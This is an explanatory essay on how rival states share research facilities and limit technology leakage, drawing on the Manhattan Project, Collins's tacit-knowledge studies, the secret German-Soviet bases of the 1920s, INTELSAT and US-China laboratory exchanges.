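# Joint research facilities between rival states and how to limit what each side learns

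## What shared sites between rivals are for, and how knowledge escapes from them

A joint facility is a site where two or more states work, test or measure together under agreed rules. Allies share many such sites. Rivals have shared some too, including the secret bases that Germany used in the Soviet Union in the 1920s, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers proposed joint AI laboratories between rivals. Each rival joins to get something it cannot get alone, while trying to keep its best technology from the other.

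The host is the state that controls the ground or owns the object under inspection, and the guest is the state it admits. Either one may hold the secrets. When a country lets a foreign rocket launch from its territory, for example, the country is the host, but the secrets inside the rocket belong to the guest. Technology leakage is a transfer of useful technical knowledge that its owner did not intend. Even a valuable drawing is not leakage if the agreement requires one partner to hand it over.

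### Three purposes

Rivals set up joint facilities to develop something, to test or verify something, or to run a machine. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) mentions an example of each. In the ITER project, rival powers share the cost and the technical problems of developing fusion power. In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together during the Cold War on methods of nuclear verification, which helped them towards arms control agreements. The American and Russian space agencies run the International Space Station with other partners, each contributing what it does well.

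A shared site's purpose determines how much the partners have to tell each other. Engineers who design a reactor together must explain their methods, because they came to combine them. A verification team needs the answer to one question, such as whether an underground explosion stayed below an agreed size, and doesn't need to know how the bomb worked. People who operate a common machine must know how to use each other's equipment and what to do when it fails, but not how to manufacture it. A site's purpose can also change. Partners who build a reactor will later have to run it, and a crew that runs a machine will probably want to improve it.

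Governments have become warier of such contact. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* reports that papers with both American and Chinese authors fell from about 55,000 in 2017 to about 45,000 in 2022, although the two governments renewed their science agreement in December 2024 with new terms on reciprocity and data security.

### Six ways knowledge leaks

Documents are the easiest form of knowledge to copy. Klaus Fuchs was a German émigré physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In June 1945 he gave a courier for Soviet intelligence a description and a detailed diagram of the bomb later dropped on Nagasaki. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) reports that when the United States ended the collaboration in 1946, the British left their written records behind, as the two governments had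 agreed, but Fuchs had taken some material out. A locked cabinet is the right defence for documents, but it does not protect them from the people who need the key.

Once a host lets a visitor past the fence, the visitor can learn by direct observation. For *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Collins (1974) asked physicists building a new kind of gas laser how they handled visitors from competing laboratories. Some showed only part of the apparatus. Others answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing, so they seemed open even when the visitor failed to ask about the things that mattered. Collins also suspected an unwritten rule that visitors could remember what they saw but not photograph it. How much a visitor learns depends on what he already knows. One of the laser's developers saw that another laboratory's success depended on a property of its transformer that most people then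 thought insignificant, and he credited his own experience for noticing. By the same reasoning, a rival's best expert is the riskiest visitor, and an escort with no technical training will not recognize when the visitor has seen something important.

People who leave take what they remember with them, even if their documents stay locked up. The former British members of Los Alamos compiled a working manual of the bomb from memory. A contract can forbid departing staff to work for a competitor or a foreign government, but it only binds people a court can reach, as the metallurgist A. Q. Khan showed when he took knowledge of uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands to Pakistan.

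A partner can learn from hardware that it captures, keeps or recovers after an accident. Fences and guards protect a machine while its owner is present, but once a failed rocket has landed on the host's territory, the owner depends on a contract that obliges the host to return the pieces. Even an intact machine does not reveal everything a partner needs to copy it. One British group told Collins that it had built what looked like an exact copy of a laser that worked elsewhere. The copy failed, nobody in the group could explain why, and they gave up.

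Measurements can leak information because instruments often record more than the question requires. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of inspectors who enter a data centre to confirm how much computing power it holds, and also learn what hardware it uses, where that hardware is vulnerable and what security systems protect it. A fence cannot prevent this when the purpose of the visit is to measure what is behind it. A contract can limit what the instrument records. The Open Skies Treaty, under which states fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, fixes the resolution of the sensors in advance and lets the observed state inspect the aircraft before take-off. For some objects, any usable measurement reveals too much, so the partners need an information barrier, which uses a device and a set of procedures to turn a secret measurement into an answer such as pass or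 fail.

Inference is the hardest channel to close, because each fact in the chain is harmless on its own and often public. In 1946 an American high-school physics teacher reportedly worked out the size of an atomic bomb from the government's published history of the project. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a later test of the same danger, the Nth Country Experiment, in which the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California gave three young physicists only unclassified material and asked them for a credible weapon design. Physical security cannot protect material that is already public, and legal action may make things worse. When the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print a writer's conjectures about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, the US Department of Energy went to court to stop it. The attempt failed, and according to MacKenzie it in effect officially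 confirmed some of the conjectures. At a joint facility, the harmless facts would be delivery schedules, staff numbers and the questions the host declines to answer.

### Why working side by side transfers more than papers

Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, and so store and copy impersonally in documents and data. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* takes this definition from the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie. Tacit knowledge, an idea from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, is skill learned by doing or watching, which documents do not fully carry. MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* gives the example of riding a bicycle. Most people can do it, but few can explain how, and nobody teaches a child to ride with a long list of instructions.

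Collins studied how tacit knowledge spreads by tracing how laboratories learned to build a new laser. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, about two years after first operating it in secret. By the summer of 1971 seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Collins interviewed their staff, and later the staff of the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. He found nobody who had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. The successful laboratories had learned through visits, telephone calls or people who changed jobs.

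Part of the explanation is secrecy. A member of the inventing laboratory said that a published article always contains enough to prove that you have done the thing, but never enough to let anyone else do it. But the experts also failed to pass on things they had no wish to hide. One source laboratory supplied the equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that took this seriously found the job impossible. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both succeeded completely. The source laboratory could not have told them that precision hardly mattered, because it did not know this itself.

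Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, later sorted what passes through personal contact into five kinds:

- concealed knowledge, the tricks that an expert keeps back or that a journal has no room to print;
- mismatched salience, where expert and learner attend to different variables, so that the expert does not mention what matters and the learner does not ask;
- ostensive knowledge, which people convey by pointing, demonstrating or letting someone feel;
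- unrecognised knowledge, a habit that makes the experiment work although nobody has noticed that it does;
- uncognised knowledge, such as the ability to form a grammatical sentence, which people use without knowing how.

A host's security rules tell staff what to withhold, but staff can knowingly withhold only what they know is important. A visitor who spends a week working in the lab may pick up an important habit without either side noticing.

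Passing on a laboratory technique can take repeated visits, as measurements of sapphire show. Physicists at Moscow State University had reported for some twenty years that sapphire had an extremely high quality factor, a measure of how long a material rings after being struck. Their figure reached 400 million, while no laboratory outside Moscow had got past about 50 million. The Russians hung the crystal from a silk thread greased with pig fat, and their exact method was too subtle to write down. In the summer of 1998 a team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high reading. He returned in the summer of 1999, and after another week of work the Glasgow laboratory measured more than 100 million.

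Nuclear weapons provide a harder test, because the learners were states with enormous resources. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995, reprinted in *Knowing Machines*), MacKenzie and Spinardi used the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial there too. Their best evidence concerns two attempts to copy the Nagasaki bomb. The Soviet team had Fuchs's diagram but nobody who had worked at Los Alamos, and its copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the design, asked for 70 people and needed many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work.

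Britain had the knowledge and more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, yet it took five years to build a bomb. The Soviet team was faster with only the papers, but this is weak evidence against the thesis because other factors affected both timelines. Much of the Soviet effort went into making plutonium in a country wrecked by war, while British ministries were slow to release skilled staff and Britain had less to spend on fissile material. The gaps in the British veterans' knowledge, which lay largely in work that others had done, are better evidence. The veterans could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but they had only a sketchy grasp of plutonium metallurgy, and none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not attack.

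MacKenzie also concedes that the first tests of the newer nuclear states all seem to have succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim about tacit knowledge. On this evidence, a lack of tacit knowledge makes a capable rival spend years repeating work but does not stop it.

Sharing a building does not by itself transfer skill. The Soviet Union sent two nuclear weapons designers to China among its technical advisers in the late 1950s, and their Chinese colleagues remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". Their silence protected their skill, but when the Soviet experts withdrew in 1960, the designers left behind shredded documents that the Chinese could still read, with useful data on implosion. More is at stake when experts do teach than in the loss of any file. In the 1970s, the US Defense Science Board's *Final Report of Task Force on Export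 of U.S. Technology* recorded its subcommittees' unanimous view that controlling design and manufacturing know-how mattered more than any other consideration.

### The host's fear and the guest's fear

While the host risks revealing too much, the guest risks being deceived. The guest examines an object the host has presented, through instruments the host has approved, and has to decide whether to believe the result. Developing the instruments jointly does not remove this doubt. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a state that helps develop a verification tool could hide a backdoor in it and later use the backdoor to feign compliance.

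Close contact can do much to ease the guest's fear, but it can also leave the guest open to deception, as the sapphire case shows. After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow physicists were convinced that the Russian figures were right, although they had not witnessed a single high reading. They stayed convinced through months of failure, even after their Russian colleague told them that the crystal he had left in Glasgow was not as good as he had said. Asked why, the leader of the Glasgow team said that after a week of working with someone you either trust him or you don't. His trust was justified, but Collins notes that cheating would have been very easy, for instance with a false time scale on the chart.

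Rivals cannot base an arms agreement on that kind of confidence. The obvious alternative is to let the guest look more closely, but the host fears this because greater access would reveal more of what it knows. A safeguard that only hides things makes the guest more suspicious.

### Leakage to the partner and leakage to a third state

A host may accept what the guest learns, because the guest has signed the agreement, gives something in return, and would lose its access if it misbehaved. None of this applies to a third state that the knowledge leaks to. The wartime bomb project shows how different the two risks are. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *British Nuclear Program* (2017) credits British scientists with a crucial role in the project's success, but says that the wish for secrecy still ruled out permanent nuclear collaboration until 1958. The worst leak, however,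 reached Moscow through the British mission.

Explicit knowledge can pass through people who don't understand it, but tacit knowledge has to come from someone who has the skill. Fuchs's diagram went through a biochemistry technician and an intelligence officer posing as a vice-consul, neither of whom had to understand it. *Collins*, an online account of the sociologist's work, quotes the finding in his 1985 book *Changing Order* that no laser builder succeeded whose informant was only a middleman. A guest who has mastered the work can carry the skill elsewhere. After the Glasgow measurement, a member of that team repeated it at Stanford on an American-grown crystal, with no Russian present.

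## What each side learned at secret shared military sites

In the 1920s and early 1930s the Reichswehr, Germany's armed forces, trained pilots and tank officers and tested poison gas at secret bases in the Soviet Union. Officers on each side saw the other as a likely enemy, and the two countries went to war in 1941. Although the Soviet Union hosted the bases, the Germans brought most of the advanced machinery. For years they had to use it on Soviet territory, and the Soviets were the people most interested in copying it.

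### From Versailles to the factory at Fili

After Germany's defeat in the First World War, the 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and forbade the country to produce aircraft, armoured vehicles, submarines, heavy artillery or chemical weapons. Allied inspectors visited German factories to enforce the ban. Ian Ona Johnson's *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration* uses German and Russian military archives to trace what followed. General Hans von Seeckt, who headed the Reichswehr until 1926, wanted a place where German specialists could keep working on the forbidden weapons without the inspectors seeing. Leon Trotsky, then head of the Red Army, wanted foreign money and expertise to rebuild an arms industry wrecked by civil war. Both men also wanted to be rid of Poland, which had gained territory from both countries.

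At Rapallo in April 1922 the two states restored diplomatic relations and gave up their financial claims on each other. The popular history site HistoryNet says they signed a secret annex on military cooperation two months later. But Speidel (1953), a former instructor at the German flying school in Lipetsk, recalled that military talks began before Rapallo and sped up after it without leading to actual treaties. He wrote that neither side could see clearly at first what it would give and get, and that they worked out the terms in practice. Contracts for particular bases came later. Until then, the partners had little in writing to cite if one thought the other was learning too much.

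The first large venture was an aircraft factory at Fili, just outside Moscow, where the German company Junkers began work in 1922. Junkers held a concession, a contract under which a foreign firm leased and ran a Soviet plant and shared the profits with the state. The Reichswehr helped fund the factory, and Soviet officials supervised it closely. Dozens of German designers and technicians went to Fili, and the Soviet government assembled a design team under a young engineer, Andrei Tupolev, to work with them. But the Soviet state was too poor to order many aircraft, and Junkers pulled out after building about 150 and losing a great deal of money.

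German participants regarded the aircraft plant at Fili as a failure. Mints, in *Рец. на*, a Russian review of Johnson's book *Faustian Bargain*, gives Johnson's case against that view. The whole Soviet air force had only 173 serviceable aircraft in 1924, so 150 more made a real difference. The Soviet government bought the Germans out in 1927, and around 1930 Fili was the only plant in the country making heavy bombers. According to HistoryNet, the bombers Tupolev's team produced there looked much like the Junkers designs of the period. Bersol, a German-backed poison gas works near Samara, also disappointed its investors, yet by 1936 it was making four tonnes of mustard gas a day for the Soviet Union. A guest that counts only its financial losses can miss how much the host has gained. At Fili, the Soviet Union kept the building, the machines and a group of engineers who had seen how the leading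 maker of all-metal aircraft worked.

### Who ran the three bases

From the mid-1920s the Reichswehr concentrated on bases it could run itself. According to Speidel, it asked the Red Army for aviation, tank and gas warfare sites, freedom to train and test there, and an exchange of experience and findings. The Red Army agreed to all of these requests.

The German defence ministry kept command of the three bases through its inspectorates. The disguised flying inspectorate oversaw Lipetsk, the inspectorate for motor transport oversaw the tank school, and the artillery inspectorate oversaw the gas site. The inspectorates chose the staff, set the training and testing programmes, and paid for them from a secret "blue budget", which the ministry cut out of its accounts before parliament saw them. A German office in Moscow organised supplies for all three bases and negotiated with the Red Army.

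Lipetsk, south-east of Moscow, was the largest of these sites. Junge's *Lipetsk, the hidden German flying school* gives the terms of the contract of 15 April 1925. It is an aviation enthusiast's account that draws on Speidel and the historian Manfred Zeidler. The Germans could fly, train and test prototypes freely. In return, the school had to keep direct connections with the Soviet air force and let Soviet pilots fly the German prototypes, and both sides had to share technical knowledge. Johnson describes the bargain more broadly, as Soviet access to all the technology at the base.

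A retired German major, Walter Stahr, ran the school for its first five years, with a Soviet officer as his link to the Red Army. The defence ministry allotted 600,000 roubles at the start and spent another 560,000 on buildings in the spring of 1927. By 1929 the annual budget had reached nearly four million Reichsmarks. About 60 to 70 Germans lived there all year, and the trainees and test teams came for the summer. Junge counts 120 fighter pilots, 100 observers and 220 ground crew trained by 1933, close to HistoryNet's figure of more than 450 airmen. Johnson's earlier War on the Rocks article, *Sowing the Wind*, puts the number of Germans who lived at Lipetsk at nearly 1,000, including mechanics and engineers. Junge says numerous Soviet pilots and technicians also learned there, but gives no total.

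The tank school near Kazan, code-named Kama, was formally established in December 1926 and began work in 1929. German officers commanded it. German companies sent ten prototype tanks, which army correspondence called "tractors", and the Red Army supplied 30 new tanks, a third of that year's production. Soviet technicians could examine and drive the German prototypes.

Accounts differ on who studied at Kama. HistoryNet says that the course took only Germans, 30 as students and 20 as instructors, and that more than 60 selected Red Army officers joined the exercises and war games. Johnson writes that the base taught more than 200 Soviet and German students over a series of summers. Everyone HistoryNet mentions adds up to only about 110 people, so counting different courses does not fully explain the gap. Johnson's figure deserves more weight because it comes from archival work. If it is right,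 Kama was more of a shared school than HistoryNet suggests.

Joint research on gas warfare began under a contract of August 1926. A team of German chemists arrived under cover of an agricultural products company and worked at Podosinki, on the edge of Moscow, where they tested ways of spraying gas from aircraft. Some of the runs were so inaccurate that the partners decided to move farther from the capital. They built a larger site near Volsk, in the Saratov region, and called it Tomka, although no place of that name existed. Scientists from both countries worked there on new agents, ways of spreading them and treatments for casualties. Because the partners designed and ran these trials together, neither could easily have kept the results from the other.

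Soviet officers also went to Germany for manoeuvres and courses. Johnson cites a Soviet list of 156 senior officers who made such visits. HistoryNet says that 17 Soviet officers took the full German general staff course.

### What the partners held back

The contract entitled Soviet engineers to much of what they learned at Lipetsk, so this was not technology leakage. The Germans protected their secrets mainly by keeping equipment in Germany. Junge gives the example of a system for sending photographs by radio from a reconnaissance aircraft to a ground station, which they never took to Lipetsk for testing. This kept Soviet engineers from studying the system at the base, but it also kept the Germans from testing it there under military conditions, which was one of the base's purposes.

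The Soviets noticed that their German partners were holding back and grew increasingly annoyed. They could also get German technology through their staff in German factories and through contracts with the firms whose prototypes were being tested. Johnson reports that in a single year, one Soviet representative arranged licences or technical help from Krupp, Rheinmetall, Daimler-Benz and others, and that some of these deals included training for Soviet engineers in German plants. The companies wanted Soviet customers, even though the German army wanted to limit what the Soviets saw. Restricting access at a shared airfield does little if the partner can get the technology from the manufacturer.

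The Soviets stole some of what they learned. Johnson's War on the Rocks article says that the Soviet air force copied German designs, and stole blueprints when the official exchange did not satisfy it. Junge adds that more and more goods reached Lipetsk with damage that looked deliberate, and that goods already in the stores were damaged too. In the early 1930s the Germans noticed Soviet technicians arriving with modern but incomplete aircraft designs, and took this as proof of spying. This is weak evidence by itself, because Soviet engineers had by then been designing modern aircraft for several years.

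Soviet officers were also careful not to show what they had learned. Junge describes visitors who inspected German equipment with great interest and flew the prototypes after a short briefing, but never showed surprise, approval or doubt. A German officer watching them could not tell which features were new to them, so he had little idea what to protect next time.

The Germans also complained that the Soviet side told them little about its latest aircraft. According to Speidel, one of their aims was to keep up with the tactics and technology of a military power that no treaty restricted. Once new agreements gave Germany more freedom in aviation, the Reichswehr moved its observer training from Lipetsk to Braunschweig. This upset the Soviets, who were already unhappy about German secrecy, so the Reichswehr expanded fighter training at Lipetsk. The number of Germans there rose to 300 in 1931,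 the base's busiest year. Each side only partly limited what the other learned, and the Soviets could press for more because the Germans still needed the airfield.

### Designs, methods and trained people

The Soviet gains in tank design are unusually well documented. M. I. Gryaznov, who was in charge of Red Army mechanisation, reported to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, on what the Soviets had gained from Kama. His list included a Krupp suspension for the T-28 tank, welding methods for three types of tank, observation devices and gun sights. Gryaznov had some reason to make an expensive project look worthwhile to his superiors, but he named particular parts on particular tanks, which is better evidence than general praise. The Red Army also adopted German methods. By 1935 the German military attaché found it using German textbooks and tactical manuals everywhere.

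The Germans also borrowed ideas from the Soviets. Johnson credits the Soviet air force with the ideas of paratroops and the dive bomber, both of which Germany later used. He also traces the three-man turret to the Soviet T-28. This turret has room for a commander, a gunner and a loader, so the commander can concentrate on directing the crew. According to Mints's review, however, the Germans arrived at the turret, and at the practice of putting a radio in every tank, by testing their own experimental vehicles at Kama. Because engineers from both countries tested tanks on the same ground for several summers, it may not be possible to tell who had the idea first.

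A side could also see an idea at a shared site and not adopt it. The Red Army helped to run the site where the Germans worked out two improvements to their tanks: freeing the commander from aiming the gun and fitting radios more widely. Yet Mints points out that in the summer of 1941, the commander of almost every Soviet production tank still had to aim the gun himself, and only tanks for company commanders and above had radios.

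The Germans' main conclusions from the trials at Tomka were that gas did not suit a fast-moving war and that gas attacks on cities from the air would cost too much and achieve too little. Such a negative result can be worth as much as a new weapon, because it frees money and people for other work. But a partner with the same data may not draw the same conclusion. The Soviet Union took part in the same trials and went on expanding its gas production.

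Germany's most important gain was probably trained people. They brought back tacit knowledge, and many went on to teach others. Men from Lipetsk became instructors in the Luftwaffe, the air force that Germany openly re-established in 1935, and the first two heads of the panzer school near Berlin had both commanded at Kama. Several hundred German officers trained in the Soviet Union at a time when the whole Reichswehr had only about 4,000.

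Historians and reviewers disagree about how much the secret work mattered to the Second World War. Johnson makes the strongest claim in the University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German-Soviet alliance*, arguing that Germany could not have started the war without it and that almost every tank Germany had at the outset came from engineering done in the Soviet Union. Mints summarizes the book more cautiously, writing that the tanks and aircraft of 1939 were designed after 1933 and were not tested at the secret bases, although their designers relied heavily on lessons from Kama and Lipetsk. Johnson also stresses how much German machine tools helped Soviet industry, but Mints considers this ordinary trade that does not belong in an account of military cooperation.

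The case is stronger for the pilots. Speidel explains that civilian schools in Germany could train a man only up to the switch to warplanes, and concludes that military flying training would have been impossible without Lipetsk. He had taught there and may have overrated it. After the school closed, German pilots trained for a time in Italy, so by 1933 at least, the Soviet Union was not the only country willing to take them. The time Germany saved by using Lipetsk still mattered, because British and French leaders had only a few years to respond to German rearmament.

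Some of what the Germans learned was wrong. According to Mints, Johnson argues that years of work in a poor and disorganised country left many German officers with contempt for the Soviet state and its army. This contempt contributed to the disastrous underestimate of Soviet strength on which Germany based its 1941 invasion.

### How secrecy from outsiders affected protection between the partners

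Both partners had strong reasons to hide the bases. The Reichswehr feared that the Allies would use the treaty violations as an excuse to occupy all of Germany. The Soviet government claimed to lead the world revolution and did not want people to know that it was working with aristocratic officers who had put down German revolutionaries. Germans who went to the bases left the army on paper and travelled under false names. At Lipetsk they wore civilian clothes or Soviet uniforms without badges of rank.

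Some of these precautions gave the host more access to the guest's equipment. The Germans had to keep their cargoes out of Poland, which lay between the two countries, so in 1925 they shipped 50 crated Fokker fighters from Stettin to Leningrad, and the Soviet air force took them on to Lipetsk by rail. At the base, the German staff group worked with seven or eight Soviet employees for every German. If the base had been open and less remote, the Germans could have brought in more of their own people and kept control of their crates.

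Secrecy also took away the usual remedies. A German officer who found a broken crate could complain to the Red Army, but his government could not protest in public or go to an outside arbitrator without revealing its own breach of the Treaty of Versailles. The Soviet government was in much the same position when the Germans withheld equipment that it thought the contract covered. The only serious penalty left was to end the cooperation, and until the early 1930s the Reichswehr needed the cooperation too much to end it.

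The Soviet side learned so much mainly because the contract for Lipetsk gave it the right to fly the prototypes and share the technical knowledge. A public treaty could have contained the same clause. Germany accepted the clause because it had few other places to go. In 1931 the Reichswehr's commander, Kurt von Hammerstein-Equord, told his officers that the relationship was "a pact with the Devil" that they would keep up for as long as the West refused to treat Germany as an equal. Germany's lack of alternatives had already weakened the protection between the partners, and secrecy weakened it further.

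The owner of Junkers, a business partner aggrieved by his losses at Fili, exposed the programme by passing details to members of the German parliament. On 3 December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported that munitions were reaching Germany from Russia under a secret plan between Reichswehr officers and the Soviet government, and the German government then fell. The report was incomplete, but archives opened since then confirm that German-funded plants in Russia had been sending weapons to the Reichswehr.

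Sources disagree about how much that government knew. Johnson's War on the Rocks article says it was largely ignorant of the army's work in the Soviet Union, while the introduction to Speidel's memoir says the chancellors and the defence and foreign ministers of the period certainly knew about the military side. Speidel briefed a later defence minister, Wilhelm Groener, on the flying. If Johnson is right, the officers who wanted the bases alone decided how much the Soviet side could see, and nobody above them could object.

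The exposure did far less damage than either partner had feared. The Allies did nothing, and their inspectors left Germany in January 1927, after stating in their final report that the country had never disarmed. Cooperation paused, then resumed with the approval of Stalin and the German foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann. Lipetsk expanded, and Kama and Tomka opened after the scandal.

Germany no longer needed the secret base at Lipetsk after December 1932, when other powers recognised its equal right to arms and it could train and test more cheaply at home. According to HistoryNet, German commanders had already decided in 1932 to leave the following year, while Junge writes that Hitler personally ordered the break in the summer of 1933. The two sides agreed terms after two months of talks. The Germans took home everything that a train or lorry could carry, including the remaining prototypes.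 The Soviet air force got the whole base, along with fifty worn-out Fokker fighters and twelve Heinkel trainers. Junge dates the handover to 18 August and the final break to 15 September, but Korrell (2007), in *Albatros- und Heinkel-Flugzeuge bei der Fliegerschule der Reichswehr in Lipezk*, dates the Reichswehr's departure to 12 October. The Red Army then opened its own air training centre at Lipetsk, and the centre still exists under another name.

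The Germans protected little by taking their prototypes home, since Soviet pilots had been entitled to fly them for eight years. The Soviet government still thought it was losing something. It had offered the Germans incentives to stay, and between 1934 and 1938 its envoys repeatedly proposed renewing the military partnership.

### The listening stations in Xinjiang

According to press accounts, the United States and China later agreed, around 1979, to monitor Soviet missile tests from secret stations in Xinjiang, the region of north-west China that bordered the Soviet Union. The Americans supplied the equipment, Chinese personnel operated it, and both countries received the data. The evidence for this is much thinner than for the German bases at Lipetsk and Kama, where historians can check contracts, budgets and internal reports from both sides. The public story of the Xinjiang stations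 rests largely on press reports and what officials later recalled. The outline is plausible, but details such as exact dates and staff numbers are too uncertain to rely on heavily.

If the outline is right, the partners needed to tell each other much less than the Germans and Soviets did. Both wanted the same signals from a third country and could use the recordings without learning how to design a receiver. At Lipetsk, the Germans and Soviets had promised to share technical knowledge, which had no obvious limit. A promise to share the data from a missile test is narrower, and each side can more easily check that the other has kept it.

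The Americans would still have had reason to worry, because Chinese operators used the equipment every day and would have learned which signals it could pick up and which it missed, even if they never opened a cabinet. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the Americans supplied black-box equipment, which a partner may use but not open or study, or older models whose loss would matter little. China's worry was that the American-built receivers might also intercept Chinese signals. Chinese operators could see where the antennas pointed, but they would have needed to understand the electronics to be sure what was being recorded.

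## Deciding what to share and what to hold back

A government planning a joint facility can avoid some of the disputes that Germany and the Soviet Union had at Lipetsk by taking four steps, in order, before it makes an offer.

1. List what the work would expose. The list should cover what visitors will see, handle, measure and overhear, as well as the documents they will receive. It should also cover what the rival could work out by adding any of this to what it already knows.
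2. Estimate how much time each item would save the rival, compared with developing the same knowledge alone or getting it from someone else.
3. Ask whether the rival's gain would hurt or help. A more accurate missile hurts, but a better lock on the rival's plutonium store probably helps.
4. Choose the topics, the partners and the level of detail. A state can share a principle, a working procedure, a finished device or the drawings needed to make one.

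Suppose a state is considering helping a rival guard a plutonium vault. The work would expose the sensors it uses, the software that links them and how guards respond to an alarm. The help might save the rival two years in protecting its material, but no time in designing warheads. The helping state would also benefit, because a thief who stole the plutonium could threaten anyone. It can therefore teach the general method to the rival's vault operators but withhold the layout and settings of its own alarms, which would help an intruder get past them.

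The time estimates are the weakest part of this procedure. The leader of the Soviet bomb team, for example, said that Fuchs's diagram saved the team little experimental work. Outside help may even hold a country back. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) argues that China's nuclear weapons programme succeeded partly because Soviet help stopped in the late 1950s and the country had to rely on itself. A planner should use a range of months instead of a single figure, and check whether the decision would be the same at both ends of the range.

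### Relative gain and shared accidents

Relative gain is how much one side improves its position compared with the other, as distinct from how much both gain. Suppose state A will finish a new system in 24 months and state B in 36, so A leads by 12 months. Sharing would save B 9 months and A 2. A would then finish in 22 months and B in 27, which cuts A's lead to 5 months:

12 + 2 − 9 = 5

Both states finish sooner, but A has given up 7 months of its lead. The result also depends heavily on the estimate of how much time B saves. If B could save 6 to 14 months, A's remaining lead could be anywhere from 8 months to nothing.

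The White House's *Space Assistance and Cooperation Policy*, which replaced a 1972 directive, said that the United States had a substantial lead in many space technologies and that officials should maintain that lead when considering any international activity or transfer.

The calculation changes when the shared knowledge prevents accidents that would hurt both sides. Suppose A thinks a serious accident in B's programme would do A as much harm as losing 60 months of lead. If sharing cuts the chance of such an accident from 20% to 5%, A avoids an expected loss of 9 months (15% of 60), which outweighs the 7 months of lead it gives up. If the chance falls only to 10%, the benefit is worth 6 months and A should refuse. With these invented figures, A breaks even when sharing lowers the chance by about 12 percentage points. A should also count any accidents the knowledge prevents in its own programme.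 But a shorter lead may tempt A to hurry, which could cause new accidents.

In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. Bucknall and colleagues write that the transfer was possible because both countries stood to gain from preventing accidental escalation, and because the early devices were so simple that Americans could explain them without revealing sensitive information about their weapons.

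### INTELSAT shared a service more readily than the means to build it

In 1964 the United States and a group of mostly allied countries founded INTELSAT, a consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members owned the satellites jointly and connected to them through ground stations on their own territory. The United States was well ahead in the technology, and wanted other countries to use the network but not to build competing ones.

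American officials therefore treated the service separately from the technology behind it. The White House's *U.S. Assistance in the Early Establishment of Communications Satellite Service* (1966) directed agencies to actively encourage ground-station links for less-developed countries. Grosselin, who has studied American satellite policy from 1958 to 1972, argues that successive governments used such cooperation as a tool of strategic competition and put it ahead of short-term economic gain.

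The rules for the technology were much stricter. Bundy (1965) sent the agencies concerned a first version in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338*, and Rostow (1967) sent an updated one in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)*. Under the 1967 policy, the United States could refuse to share technology critical to building a communications satellite if the recipient would use it in a way that conflicted with the single global system. Officials could withhold complete satellites and launch rockets, their components, detailed engineering drawings, production techniques and launch services. They could freely share ground stations, general concepts, descriptions of spacecraft and ordinary scientific publications.

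A foreign engineer could therefore learn what a satellite did and how to communicate through it, but not how to manufacture one. This fits the Defense Science Board's later view that design and manufacturing know-how mattered most. Under the policy, officials judged each doubtful request separately and could investigate how the recipient meant to use the technology instead of taking its word.

The stated aim of the restrictions was to protect the single network, but they probably served a military purpose too, since rockets that launch satellites can also be turned into missiles. They did not stop France, which resented depending on American launches and later developed its own launchers. American officials also found it hard to make exceptions. When Canada asked for help with a domestic satellite, one official warned that if the United States launched a system wholly independent of INTELSAT,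 it would have no way to refuse the same help to the Europeans.

INTELSAT is only a partial precedent for rivals, because most of its founders were American allies. The Soviet Union led a separate organisation, Intersputnik, but by 1979 it also had a ground station that worked with INTELSAT. The United States could safely share ground stations with a rival because the stations did not help the rival build or launch satellites.

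### What the nuclear laboratories discussed and refused to discuss

The American nuclear weapons laboratories faced a harder choice in the 1990s, because their partners designed weapons too. After the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia began to work directly with Russian weapons institutes to protect nuclear weapons and material from theft. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, hoped to build a similar programme with China because he was worried about the security of the material in its weapons complex.

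The China Academy of Engineering Physics, the Chinese weapons laboratory, was interested in much more than safeguards. When Hecker visited in October 1994, his hosts listed possible topics, including shock-wave physics, laser fusion and computational physics, all of which have uses in weapons research. Hecker recommended starting with scientific research, the conversion of defence work to civilian uses, nonproliferation and weapons safety. The State Department limited the first stage to nonproliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear material. Most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and about possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

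In *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, Prindle (1998) describes exchanges that scientists ran unofficially, though a group drawn from six parts of the American government checked that their dealings supported official policy. Prindle managed Sandia's China projects, so she had a stake in the programme's success. Each side paid its own costs. The programme was meant to lay the foundations for later cooperation, while the much better funded programme with Russia was mainly for dealing with an existing danger.

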